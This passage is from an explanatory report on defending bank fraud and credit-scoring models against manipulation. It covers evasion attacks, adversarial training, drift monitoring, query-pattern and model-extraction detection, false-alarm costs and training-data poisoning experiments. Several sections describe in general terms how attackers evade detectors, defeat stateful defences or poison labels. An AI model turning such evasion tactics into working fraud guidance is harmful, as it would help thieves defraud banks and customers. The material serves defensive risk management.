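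A bank can't reliably choose a model from the results of either protocol. One ignores validity, so it includes attacks that nobody could carry out. The other discards invalid records, which removes nearly all the attacks that matter and leaves a ranking close to the one on honest data. The neural network, for example, scores 0.432 on IEEE-CIS under this protocol and 0.433 when nobody attacks it. FraudBench ran Square Attack, its main test of tree models, only under these two protocols. It therefore doesn't establish how XGBoost compares with the other models against an attacker who submits valid records, which is what most banks need to know.

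Changing the attack can affect the score even more than changing the protocol. On one card dataset, XGBoost scored 0.774 against Square Attack but 0.002 against HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump normally searches for the decision boundary without a fixed limit on how much it changes the input, so larger changes may explain some of the gap. Even so, a bank that had run only Square Attack would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

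FraudBench was also limited to a tenth of each dataset and three random seeds. It probably underestimates attackers who can choose between categories, because a change of at most 0.1 can't turn a "no" into a "yes". The repair step would normally restore the original category, whereas a real thief can go to a different kind of shop.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks against a model and adds them, correctly labelled, to its training data. In FraudBench, it helped the neural network on all three datasets that had validity rules. Under the strictest protocol, the Lending Club score rose from 0.105 to 0.316, while the other two rose by less than 0.1. It didn't help on the fourth dataset, a card dataset with no meaningful rules.

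Adversarial training can also ruin a model. Simonetto and colleagues trained five designs of neural network on Lending Club data. Before adversarial training, all five had an accuracy of 66% to 70% on unaltered loans, but four fell below 8% under attack. Adversarial training raised one design's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, and also raised its accuracy on unaltered loans. But the design that had been the most robust, with 53.6% accuracy under attack, dropped to 12.1% under attack and 15.6% on unaltered loans. Another fell to zero on both. A bank therefore can't assume that a defence that worked on one model will work on another, even with the same data.

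The most detailed evidence for lending comes from *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026), which used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three types of model. The attacks could change only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. This list is generous to the attacker, because a credit bureau would normally supply the card balance.

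They trained each model on one kind of attack and tested it on the others. FGSM makes one fixed-size change in the direction of the gradient. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold. Salt-and-pepper noise sets random fields to extreme values without using the gradient. The table shows the share of defaults caught by their transformer, a type of neural network.

| Training data | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
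|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| FGSM attacks | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| A mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

After training on FGSM, the model caught far more defaults among attacked loans than among unaltered ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the changeable fields by a fixed amount, and the model learned to recognise the shift. The models' results on repaid loans were identical with and without the attack, which suggests that only the defaulters' records had been altered. If so, the model could identify defaulters from the alteration alone. Real applicants would not all overstate income by the same amount, and some who repay also exaggerate. The 94.4% is a poor guide to how well the model would detect defaults in applications altered by a real broker, and a bank should test a hardened model with attacks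 that it did not train on.

FGSM training raised overall accuracy on unaltered loans from 82.4% to 84.6%, but it also reduced the share of defaults caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. Most borrowers repay, so a model that approves more loans can become more accurate while missing more defaults. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture when the attacker's method is unknown. This nearly eliminated the loss in default detection for the transformer, but their simpler neural network still lost about five percentage points. The general pattern held on data from a second lending platform.

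Lenders also need to check calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model gives a group of loans a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default. If the model is poorly calibrated, the lender charges the wrong interest rate even when it approves the right people. When Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked one neural network trained on credit data, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates rose from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points. After adversarial training, the gap under attack was about 3 points.

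The same training barely improved the model's ability to rank borrowers under attack. The attack had cut the chance that the model scored a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower from 73.5% to 65.8%, and the training raised it only to 66.6%. Baviskar also estimates that the attack raised the portfolio's expected loss by 5%. A lender should not use that figure for planning, because the attack could make good borrowers look worse as well as bad ones look better. Applicants only make themselves look better, which would lower the loss that the model predicts while actual losses went up.

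Tree models need their own versions of adversarial training. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) build each tree against a formal description of what the attacker can do, and report that the models were accurate and nearly insensitive to attack on three public datasets. How the attacker's changes are measured matters here too. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), earlier training against attacks that changed few fields made a model weaker against attacks measured by the total size of the change.

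FraudBench also tested simpler defences. Cutting off extreme input values made no difference on Lending Club and lowered the scores on the other three datasets. The ensemble did worse still under the strictest protocol, scoring 0.030 on IEEE-CIS against 0.412 for the undefended neural network. These two scores may not be fully comparable, because the gradient attack doesn't directly apply to XGBoost, one of the ensemble's members.

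For many lenders, verifying applicants' data is probably a better first step than retraining the model. If the bank confirms every stated income with the employer or from bank statements, applicants can no longer change that field freely. The testers can then hold that field fixed in the attack, rerun it, and measure how much the check helps. Adversarial training with a slow, realistic attack may also be impractical. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that running CaFA on every batch of training data could take too long.

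None of these defences shows that a model will recognise a new kind of fraud. Zaro tested four intrusion detectors on altered versions of familiar attacks and on a type of attack left out of their training. XGBoost caught 99.7% of the altered attacks but on average only 40.2% of the unfamiliar ones. The gap ranged from 24 to 72 percentage points across the four models. These results are for network attacks rather than card fraud, but a bank should still report its detection rates for altered and unfamiliar fraud separately. It can measure the rate for unfamiliar fraud by leaving one known type out of a model's training and then testing the model on that type.

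### An illustrative release rule

The last test got 8% of flagged frauds past version 31 of the illustrative bank's fraud model, which is now in use. Suppose the true rate for version 32, the next monthly release, is 12%. If every thief used the tested attacks, 32 more of the 800 frauds flagged each day would get through, at a cost of $9,600 a day. The bank needs enough test records to detect an increase from 8% to 12%.

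| Flagged frauds tested on each version | Chance of detecting a true rise from 8% to 12% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 38% |
| 700 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

These figures assume a separate random sample for each version and a statistical test that reports a rise 5% of the time when there is none. With 200 records, the bank would usually miss the problem.

Testers can use fewer frauds if they run attacks with the same frauds on both versions of the model and compare only those with different results. Suppose 6% of the frauds get past version 32 but not version 31, and 2% get past version 31 but not version 32. About 310 frauds then give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in successful attacks. The sample should include only one fraud per stolen card, because payments on the same card tend to succeed or fail together. It should also exclude frauds that either version was trained on, since a model often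 does better on examples it has seen.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hold back good models and miss gradual increases in the attack success rate. With a 5% false alarm rate and twelve releases a year, the bank would have a 46% chance of holding back at least one good model. If the attack success rate rose by one percentage point a month, most individual comparisons would not detect the change, even though the rate would go from 8% to 20% in a year.

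A fixed ceiling avoids most of this. Before each release, the bank runs the attack on 1,000 flagged frauds and holds the new version back if more than 100 get through. A model with a true evasion rate of 8% would fail about once in a hundred tests, while one with a true rate of 12% would fail 97% of the time. The bank still runs the paired comparison, but uses it to decide what to investigate. The credit model's 2% limit needs a similar margin. If 20 of 1,000 refused applications get through, the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

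Holding a model back can also let more fraud through. Suppose version 32 catches 81% of ordinary frauds and version 31 catches 80%. Version 32 would stop 10 more frauds a day if no fraudsters used the tested attacks, and 23 fewer if they all did. The two versions break even when about 30% of frauds use those attacks. The bank doesn't know the actual share, but investigators can estimate it from recent cases. This is a reason to let the head of risk override the rule, with a written explanation and an expiry date.

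While version 32 is on hold, version 31 stays in use and slowly goes out of date, so the bank should set a deadline of perhaps two weeks. In that time, the developers can find which fields the successful attacks changed, then verify those fields, add a fixed rule or retrain the model. They should test the repaired model on frauds they didn't use for the repair.

A new attack may get 15% of frauds past both version 31, which is already in use, and version 32, its proposed replacement. Version 32 then fails the release rule, but holding it back doesn't reduce fraud from this attack because version 31 has the same weakness. The bank should use whichever version loses less money and treat the weakness as a problem that already affects its decisions.

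## Watching live traffic and telling attack from drift

Attack tests show which tricks could get past a model. To find out whether anyone is using those tricks, a bank has to watch the payments and applications that arrive each day. Most banks already measure drift in this traffic, but the usual measures can stay flat while the amount of missed fraud doubles.

### The standard drift measures

The population stability index (PSI) is a number that measures how far the distribution of a score or input has moved from a baseline. The bank divides the range into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

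PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the baseline share in bin *i* and aᵢ is the current share. Identical distributions give a PSI of zero. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. By these thresholds, a PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the bank has to rebuild the model.

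These thresholds ignore the sample size. Suppose the illustrative bank sorts its credit applicants into ten equal bins by score, and the share in the riskiest bin doubles from 10% to 20% while the others shrink evenly. The PSI is 0.081, so by the customary rule nobody needs to act. But with 2,000 applications a day, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.0085 on only one day in twenty. In small portfolios, the PSI can cross the thresholds by chance. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bins, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials in which nothing had changed.

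A bank can calculate a better threshold from the distribution of the PSI when nothing has changed. That distribution is approximately chi-squared with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the two sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend using this approximation only with at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected in each bin. An empty bin makes the PSI undefined. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, is still defined when a bin is empty in one sample, but for small shifts its values are about an eighth as large, so a bank that switched to it and kept the 0.1 threshold would make its alarm much less sensitive.

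The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value. With large samples, it flags trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 customers whose male share rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would consider the change important.

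One answer is to test whether the shift exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points in any risk category. Potgieter and colleagues develop a statistic for this. The test suits a lender worried about a changing mix of borrowers, but it can miss an attack that causes large losses while affecting only a tiny share of the traffic.

### Two hundred frauds that slip through

Suppose thieves learn to disguise 200 of the 800 frauds that the illustrative bank's model normally flags each day. Recall falls from 80% to 60%, and missed frauds rise from 200 to 400 a day. At $300 each, the additional missed frauds cost the bank $60,000 a day. The number of flagged payments falls from 2,000 to 1,800.

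With two bins, flagged and unflagged, the PSI is about 0.00002. The customary alarm level is 0.1, which is 5,000 times higher. Even if the model broke down and flagged only one payment all day, the PSI would reach only 0.015, because flagged payments are a small share of the total. With ten equal bins, each would hold 100,000 payments, so a fraud whose score slipped just below the threshold would stay in the top bin and leave the PSI at zero. A bank that uses PSI on fraud scores should add narrow bins on both sides of the decision threshold.

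The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't help either. With a million payments and a fixed baseline, it raises an alarm at the usual 5% level only when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions reaches about 0.14 percentage points. The 200 payments create a gap of 0.02 points.

A control chart does much better. It plots the flagged count each day and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from its mean. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a steady rate, the standard deviation is √2,000, or about 45, so a fall of 200 is about 4.5 standard deviations. The two-bin PSI contains the same information. Multiplied by a million payments, it is about 21, whose square root gives 4.6 standard deviations, so the problem is the 0.1 threshold.

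Real counts vary more than this, because shoppers behave differently at weekends and frauds come in batches. Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues warn in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* that with very large samples, standard limits are often so tight that most points fall outside them. Laney's correction, described in *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, widens the limits to match the actual variation. The bank expresses each day's count in Poisson standard deviations from the mean, averages the absolute differences between successive days and divides by 1.128. It then multiplies the width of the limits by the result. If the flagged count has a standard deviation of 200, the limits move from about 134 either side of the mean to 600, and a fall of 200 is then within them.

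A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can still find it by adding up small shortfalls over many days. Let yᵢ be the number of standard deviations by which day *i*'s count lies above the mean. To detect a fall, the bank calculates

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − ½)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. On ordinary days the ½ keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If the count drops by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about ½ a day. A matching sum detects rises. The detection times below come from run lengths in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook.

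| Real standard deviation of the flagged count | Size of a fall of 200 | Average days to an alarm, ordinary chart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.5 standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |

When nothing has changed, the ordinary chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days and the CUSUM about once in 465. Many firms run both because the ordinary chart detects large shifts faster. Removing predictable variation also speeds up detection. If comparing each Monday only with other Mondays cuts the standard deviation from 200 to 100, the table shows that the CUSUM takes four days instead of ten, which saves about $360,000 in this attack. After fixing a weakness, the bank can restart the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. If the fix has failed and the count is still one standard deviation low, the CUSUM then raises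 an alarm in about six days.

The bank should chart confirmed frauds as well as alerts. Investigators review alerts within days, and in this attack they would confirm 600 frauds a day instead of 800. That drop is about seven Poisson standard deviations, a clearer signal than the fall in alerts. But confirmed frauds would also fall if thieves had gone to another bank, so the chart alone can't distinguish missed fraud from a real decline in fraud.

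Neither chart would detect the ring from earlier sections, because its 300 extra frauds a day leave both counts unchanged. Thieves who know about the charts could also keep the counts steady by sending 200 clumsy payments a day on cards they know are useless.

### Gaps that better statistics can't close

As Solozobov found, monitoring without labels can't detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and fraud. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, who work at American Express, explain this by splitting the joint distribution of inputs *x* and outcomes *y* into two parts:

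P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Without labels, a bank can observe the mix of payments that arrive, P(x), but not the chance that each kind is fraudulent, P(y | x). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that monitoring for risk decisions should therefore assume by default that labels are missing.

Many banks test one input field at a time, which misses changes in how fields combine. For example, night-time payments and electronics purchases might each keep their usual share while far more electronics purchases take place at night. Tan and colleagues compare all the fields at once. They split the training data, a reference sample and the new data into batches, measure how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, and test whether the two sets of distances differ. Working in batches takes much less computing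 time than repeatedly comparing the full samples, but they demonstrated it only on simulated data.

A drift detector can also miss an attack because of the dates it compares. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) that a detector comparing two adjacent windows of equal length misses any pattern that repeats at that interval. Suppose a bank compares each week with the week before, and a fraud ring attacks every Saturday. The first week of attacks differs from the week before, but each later week matches the one before it, so a bank that dismisses the first alarm won't get another.

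However, when Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-week windows mainly detected the leak, while one-day windows kept raising alarms at weekends. The remedy is to run several comparisons. In their simulations, a detector with a fixed reference window of 100 records missed a repeating pattern, but one with a window of 150 detected it in at least nine out of ten runs. A bank could compare each week with both the previous week and a fixed period from before the model went live.

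### Signs of someone searching for a weakness

An attacker who can't inspect the model usually has to try many versions of the same record before one works. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this search instead of judging each input alone. The detector stores past queries and raises an alarm when too many are nearly identical. On a loan quotation tool, for example, an applicant might repeatedly enter the same employer and address while raising the stated income from $40,000 to $41,000 to $42,000.

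The first detectors of this kind could link queries only by account or internet address, according to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). The later Blacklight detector removed that limit by reducing each query to short codes that it can quickly compare across all users. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced an attack called OARS, which uses the detector's rejections to determine how far apart its queries must be to avoid detection. OARS defeated four detectors, including Blacklight, and kept a high success rate against several modified versions.

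*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports a stronger detector. In one of its tests, Blacklight let 35% of HopSkipJump attacks and 55% of another kind succeed, while the new detector stopped them all. OARS could still get through, but only by adding so much noise that, according to the paper, it defeated the purpose of the attack. That is reassuring for images, where a person would notice the noise, but less so for loan applications, where a large change to the stated income and loan purpose can still leave an ordinary-looking form.

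The number of queries also matters. The second attack needed about 41,000 to get past Blacklight. A broker limited to 60 quotes an hour would need about a month to make that many on one account, and a card thief could never make that many payments. But attackers are learning to use fewer queries. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues describe a method that targets a few well-chosen fields and needed about 75% fewer queries on card fraud data.

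A bank that detects such a search shouldn't show the user a special error message, because OARS exploits that kind of signal. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that a detector whose query log is shared by all users can also leak information about them. If a lender visibly rejected near-duplicates, someone could submit a neighbour's details to find out whether the neighbour had applied. It is safer to alert staff privately and either return an ordinary answer or ask for proof of identity.

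A thief who changes a fraudulent payment only until it goes through will often leave its score just below the threshold. Suppose 500 of the illustrative bank's payments normally score in a narrow band there. If all 200 disguised frauds land in that band, the count rises by about nine Poisson standard deviations. If they land lower, in a region that normally holds 50,000 payments, the count rises by less than one standard deviation.

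Little public evidence shows how often this crowding occurs in live payments. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) supports the general idea, describing MD3, a method that tracks changes near the model's decision boundary, as a reliable indicator of drift that needs no labels. It also warns that attackers study the detection system first and try to hide their activity, so a careful attacker would stay further from the boundary. Honest behaviour can cause crowding too, for example when a broker advises clients to borrow slightly less so that the lender will approve them.

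**Linked accounts.** Per-account limits do little against an attacker who has many accounts. Fifty accounts each requesting 20 quotes an hour are far below the limit of 60, but together they collect 24,000 quotes a day. The bank should count requests by device, phone number, home address and the bank account that would receive the loan, as well as by login. These links can mislead, since students in one building or staff in one office share an internet address, but a shared payout account is much stronger evidence.

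### Detecting someone who is copying a model

Someone trying to copy a model has to cover the whole range of inputs, so their queries tend to be more varied than an ordinary customer's. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) used this in an early detector, *PRADA*, which examines the distances among a user's successive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution looks unnatural. They reported that it detected every extraction attack known at the time with no false positives.

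*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), however, points out that such detectors fail against attackers who adapt, work together, or send records from a real dataset instead of artificial ones. According to *Privacy Side Channels*, no extraction detector combined queries across users as of 2023, so an attacker could defeat them all by opening many accounts.

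Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, use a neural network to summarise each user's queries and track how their distribution changes. They report that the method also caught attackers who knew about the detector. However, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that methods based on query patterns are good at detecting large numbers of structured queries but tend to falter when attackers imitate normal users.

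A dishonest loan broker who is copying a lender's model is among the hardest attackers to tell from normal traffic, because the broker can request quotes for thousands of genuine applicants. The lender has a better chance of noticing that few of the quotes lead to business. If honest brokers request about five quotes per application, one who requests 1,000 quotes and submits ten applications warrants a phone call. To lower that ratio, the broker would have to submit more applications or request fewer quotes, which would slow the copying.

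The lender can also reveal less in each reply. Before it has verified someone's identity, it could show a range of interest rates, such as 11% to 13%, instead of an exact rate, though some honest customers would then go to a competitor that quoted an exact rate. Some published defences alter the model's answers to corrupt the copy, but a lender can hardly quote false rates to people who may be real applicants.

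### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a vendor offers the illustrative bank a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On a day with 200 attacks among 1,000,000 payments, the alerts would be as follows:

| | Payments | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 180 |
| Other payments | 999,800 | 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,178 |

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are real attacks. The bank's investigators now review 2,000 alerts a day, and the detector would add about five times that many. If each review costs $4, the extra alerts cost about $41,000 a day, while catching all 180 attacks saves at most $54,000. On days without an attack, the bank would spend almost as much and save nothing. The detector would pay for itself only if attacks were under way on at least about three days in four.

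To match the 40% precision of the fraud model, the detector could produce no more than 270 false alerts a day, or one in about 3,700 payments. This is hard to demonstrate. A vendor that tested 3,000 honest payments and saw no false alerts has shown only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 false alerts a day. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) stresses that investigators have limited time and stop taking alerts seriously if most of them are wrong.

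Requiring two signals sharply reduces false alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 162 of the attacks and only about 100 other payments, so 62% of the joint alerts would be real. In practice the mistakes overlap. A concert ticket sale can produce thousands of nearly identical payments within minutes, many from shared office networks, and both detectors would flag them. The bank should measure joint false alarms on its own past traffic before it relies on an estimate that assumes independence.

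Grouping also helps. Twenty suspicious payments from one device make one case for an investigator, who can judge them together better than separately.

False alarms also add up across drift measures. A bank that tests 100 inputs every day at the usual 5% level should expect five false alarms a day. With 100 independent CUSUM charts, it would expect about one every five days. The bank should decide how many false alarms its staff can investigate each month, then set its alarm levels to match.

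### Deciding whether it is an attack

Before the labels arrive, attacks and ordinary events can both appear only as drift and set off the same alarm. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) gives the example of an online shop with an unusually popular sale item. The sale changes the traffic, as a fraud attack would, but it leads the fraud model to flag genuine customers rather than miss fraud.

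A system built at the fraud detection company Feedzai adds an explanation to each alarm, listing the payments and fields that contributed most to it. This saves investigators time, because many purchases of one games console suggest a different cause from many payments from new accounts to one merchant. Its developers ran the system on more than 22 million online transactions from five real fraud datasets and asked fraud experts to judge 100 of its reports.

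The most useful difference is that an attack depends on the model in use. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* describes adversarial drift as change aimed at the deployed classifier, while a recession or a holiday takes no account of where the bank has set its threshold. This gives investigators several things to check:

| Evidence | Suggests ordinary drift | Suggests an attack |
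|---|---|---|
| Where the scores moved | Across the whole range | Into the region just below the threshold |
| Which fields changed | Some that customers can't choose, such as bureau records | Mostly those an attacker can set |
| Who is involved | Thousands of unrelated customers | A few devices, brokers or payout accounts |
| When it began | With a holiday, a sale or a price rise | After a run of declined attempts |
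| Scores from a second model that never makes decisions | Move in a similar way | Stay high while the live model's scores fall |

None of these checks is conclusive. An attack that fools the live model may also fool the second one, so similar movement in both doesn't rule out an attack. An attack and genuine drift can also happen at the same time. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker can inject misleading records during a genuine change, either to hide it or to exaggerate it. Thieves who wait for the December shopping season get much of this cover without injecting any records. Until investigators know the cause, the bank should avoid retraining on the affected data, since an attacker may have corrupted its labels.

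A few phone calls can often show whether a change is an attack or drift. Suppose 25 of the usual 500 payments in the narrow band just below the threshold are frauds. If investigators call the cardholders behind 20 payments chosen at random from the band, they should find about one fraud on a normal day and about six with the 200 disguised frauds added. At $4 a call this costs $80, but it works only when the bank already knows from a signal where to look.

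### Random review

To catch attacks that produce no signal, the bank can review a random sample of the payments it has let through, much as Raff and colleagues propose. Calling customers the next day cuts the wait for labels on the sampled payments from about ten days to one.

The cost of checking depends on which payments the bank samples. Missed frauds make up about 0.02% of the payments it lets through. The bank would have to check about 45,000 of these payments to have roughly an 80% chance of noticing in one day that the rate has doubled, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At $4 each, the checks would cost $180,000, three times what the attack costs in a day.

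Sampling the riskier payments is far cheaper. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring payments that the bank lets through each day normally contain 100 of its 200 missed frauds, and the disguised frauds raise the number in this group to 300. A random sample of 600 from the group would contain, on average, three frauds on a normal day and nine during the attack. If the bank raises an alarm at seven or more, it detects the attack on about 79% of attack days and has a false alarm on about 3% of normal days, or roughly once a month. The calls cost $2,400 a day.

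An attack whose payments all score very low would escape this sample, so the bank could add 400 calls a day spread across all the other payments it lets through. These calls would normally find only one fraud every few weeks, which makes them nearly useless for daily detection. But with both samples, every payment the bank lets through has a known chance of selection, so over a year the bank can estimate its missed fraud without relying on customers to notice and report it. Each fraud found in the first sample represents about 33 in its group, and each found in the second represents about 2,400.

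The whole programme costs $4,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year. With a daily recall check alone, the attack could run for eleven days and cost an extra $660,000. If the sample reduces that to two days, it saves $540,000 per attack, so about three such attacks a year would cover the programme's cost. The saving is smaller if the CUSUM chart would have caught the attacks anyway, and larger for the ring whose 300 extra frauds leave the alert counts unchanged.

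These figures leave out the annoyance to customers, nearly all of whom will have made genuine payments. The bank could send text messages for a few cents each, but some people ignore them and others confirm payments without checking them. It should track the response rate, because fraud may be more common among people who don't reply.

The sample has to stay random to serve as a measurement. Investigators prefer promising cases, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes a system that chooses payments for review and feeds the answers into a model trained on recent cases. This can improve the fraud model, but cases chosen because they look suspicious provide little information about frauds that look innocent.

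In lending, staff can verify a few approved applications immediately instead of waiting a year for defaults. Suppose the illustrative bank works with 100 brokers and each week checks the income and employment behind two approved loans from each, at $40 a check, or $8,000 a week in total. If half of one broker's approved loans rest on false statements, the bank has a 75% chance of finding one in the first week and 94% within two. After two weeks the broker has cost the bank up to $560,000, compared with $4.8 million if it waits 120 days for missed instalments. Staff have to check directly with the employer or the applicant's bank, since a broker who invents an income can also forge a payslip.

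## Protecting training data and retraining

When a fraud model misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the bank records the payment as genuine and trains the next version of the model on it. An outsider can therefore corrupt the training data with only the access of an ordinary customer. Never retraining the model would remove this weakness, but the model would fall further behind with each new kind of fraud.

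### How misleading records get in

Suppose the illustrative bank's fraud model lets through 500 small petrol-station payments a day. Fifty of them are frauds, and customers notice only ten of those. The true fraud rate is 10%, but the labels show 2%, so the next version of the model will rate these payments as much safer than they are. Late reports make this worse, because a bank that trains on payments up to yesterday includes recent frauds that are still labelled as legitimate.

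Customers can corrupt labels in the opposite direction by disputing payments they really made, usually to get their money back. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 payments a month and five are fraudulent. If a rival arranges 45 false disputes, the shop's apparent fraud rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the next version of the model may start blocking the shop's customers. Thieves could also gain if the extra false alarms led the bank to raise its threshold.

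In lending, training data can mislead a model even when every label is correct. The ring described earlier, for example, repays a hundred small loans before the lender retrains. Those loans are only 0.24% of the 42,000 that the illustrative bank approves in a month, but the ring can pick a profile that few honest customers share. If the bank has 150 past borrowers with that profile and 15 of them defaulted, the ring's loans lower the apparent default rate from 10% to 6%. The ring has to wait for this effect, because the bank doesn't judge a loan until twelve months have passed.

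Attackers can also poison a model through outside data. Firms should already protect their stored training data well, so attackers may find it easier to add records through retraining or external sources, according to *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a study from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz. The illustrative bank buys a device-risk score and can't see how the vendor produces it. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromise at an AI vendor could spread through banks, notes that a poisoned update is hard for customers to spot if it passes the vendor's own checks. If the update makes an anti-money-laundering system rank its alerts badly, no loss appears at first.

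Employees have the most direct access. At the illustrative bank, 61 user accounts can change fraud labels, and using one to mark a friend's fraudulent transactions as genuine would take no technical skill. An employee who can change a model's settings can alter its output without touching the data, as happened at the trading firm Two Sigma.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

A lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved, and a fraud team sees them only for the payments that investigators review or customers dispute. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It hides a credit model's wrongful refusals and some of the fraud that a fraud model misses.

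Suppose 1,000 people who have recently changed jobs apply for loans. Loan officers approve 100 of them after seeing proof of large savings, which the model's data doesn't include, and three of the 100 default. A model retrained on those loans would predict a 3% default rate for job-changers and might approve all of the next 1,000. If 900 of those lack such savings and default at 12%, the bank gets 111 defaults instead of the 30 it expected. An attacker can also exploit the missing data by taking out and repaying a few loans, which affect the retrained model most where the lender has few outcomes of its own.

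Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, but they can't check these estimates because the loans were never made. To get real outcomes, the illustrative bank could randomly approve 10 of the 600 applicants it would otherwise refuse each day, lending each at most $1,000. If a fifth default and each default costs $800, the bank loses about $584,000 a year before counting interest from the rest. It should exclude applicants who plainly can't afford the repayments, although this means it will get no repayment data on them.

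For fraud, the random calls described earlier fill the same gap. The bank should also record whether each label is confirmed fraud, confirmed genuine or only assumed genuine, so that it can give assumed labels less weight in training.

### What the poisoning experiments found

In one of the more realistic experiments, *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues attacked six fraud models. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, with mostly synthetic frauds added. The simulated attacker studied the past transfers of 30 customers and trained a substitute model on older data. The attacker tested each fraud on the substitute, lowering the amount until it passed, and then submitted it to the bank. Frauds that the bank's model missed entered its training data labelled as genuine, and the attacker tried larger amounts after each retraining.

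Over two months, attackers who didn't know the bank's algorithm or training data stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. An attacker with full knowledge stole up to €1,029,231.

The effects of ordinary evasion and poisoning can't be separated in these sums, because the experiment had no frozen model for comparison. The simulation also protected a victim only after the model caught a fraud, whereas many real customers would notice and complain within two months. The attacker needed malware on the victims' devices and a dataset of real bank transfers, which Paladini and colleagues concede is hard to get.

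Other researchers assume the attacker has more access. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) argues that earlier poisoning studies gave attackers more leverage than some realistic settings allow, a criticism that applies to several tests on financial data. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), Kure, Sarkar and colleagues changed labels directly in a dataset of a million insurance claims. The survey by Zeng and colleagues includes a simpler test, on artificial data with two fields, in which the attacker adds a few records at every update.

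| Experiment | Data corrupted | Damage | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paladini and colleagues | 0.01% to 0.02% of transfers | €41,995 to €388,342 stolen | Malware on customers' devices and a similar bank dataset |
| Kure and colleagues | 5% of labels | Recall fell from 88% to 47% | Permission to edit labels |
| Kühlem and colleagues | A few added records | Backdoor worked well on one insurance dataset, poorly on another | A way to add chosen records to the training data |
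| Repeated updates, in Zeng and colleagues | A few records in each of 15 updates | Error rate of 0.73% after ten updates and 30% after fifteen | A way to add records to every update |

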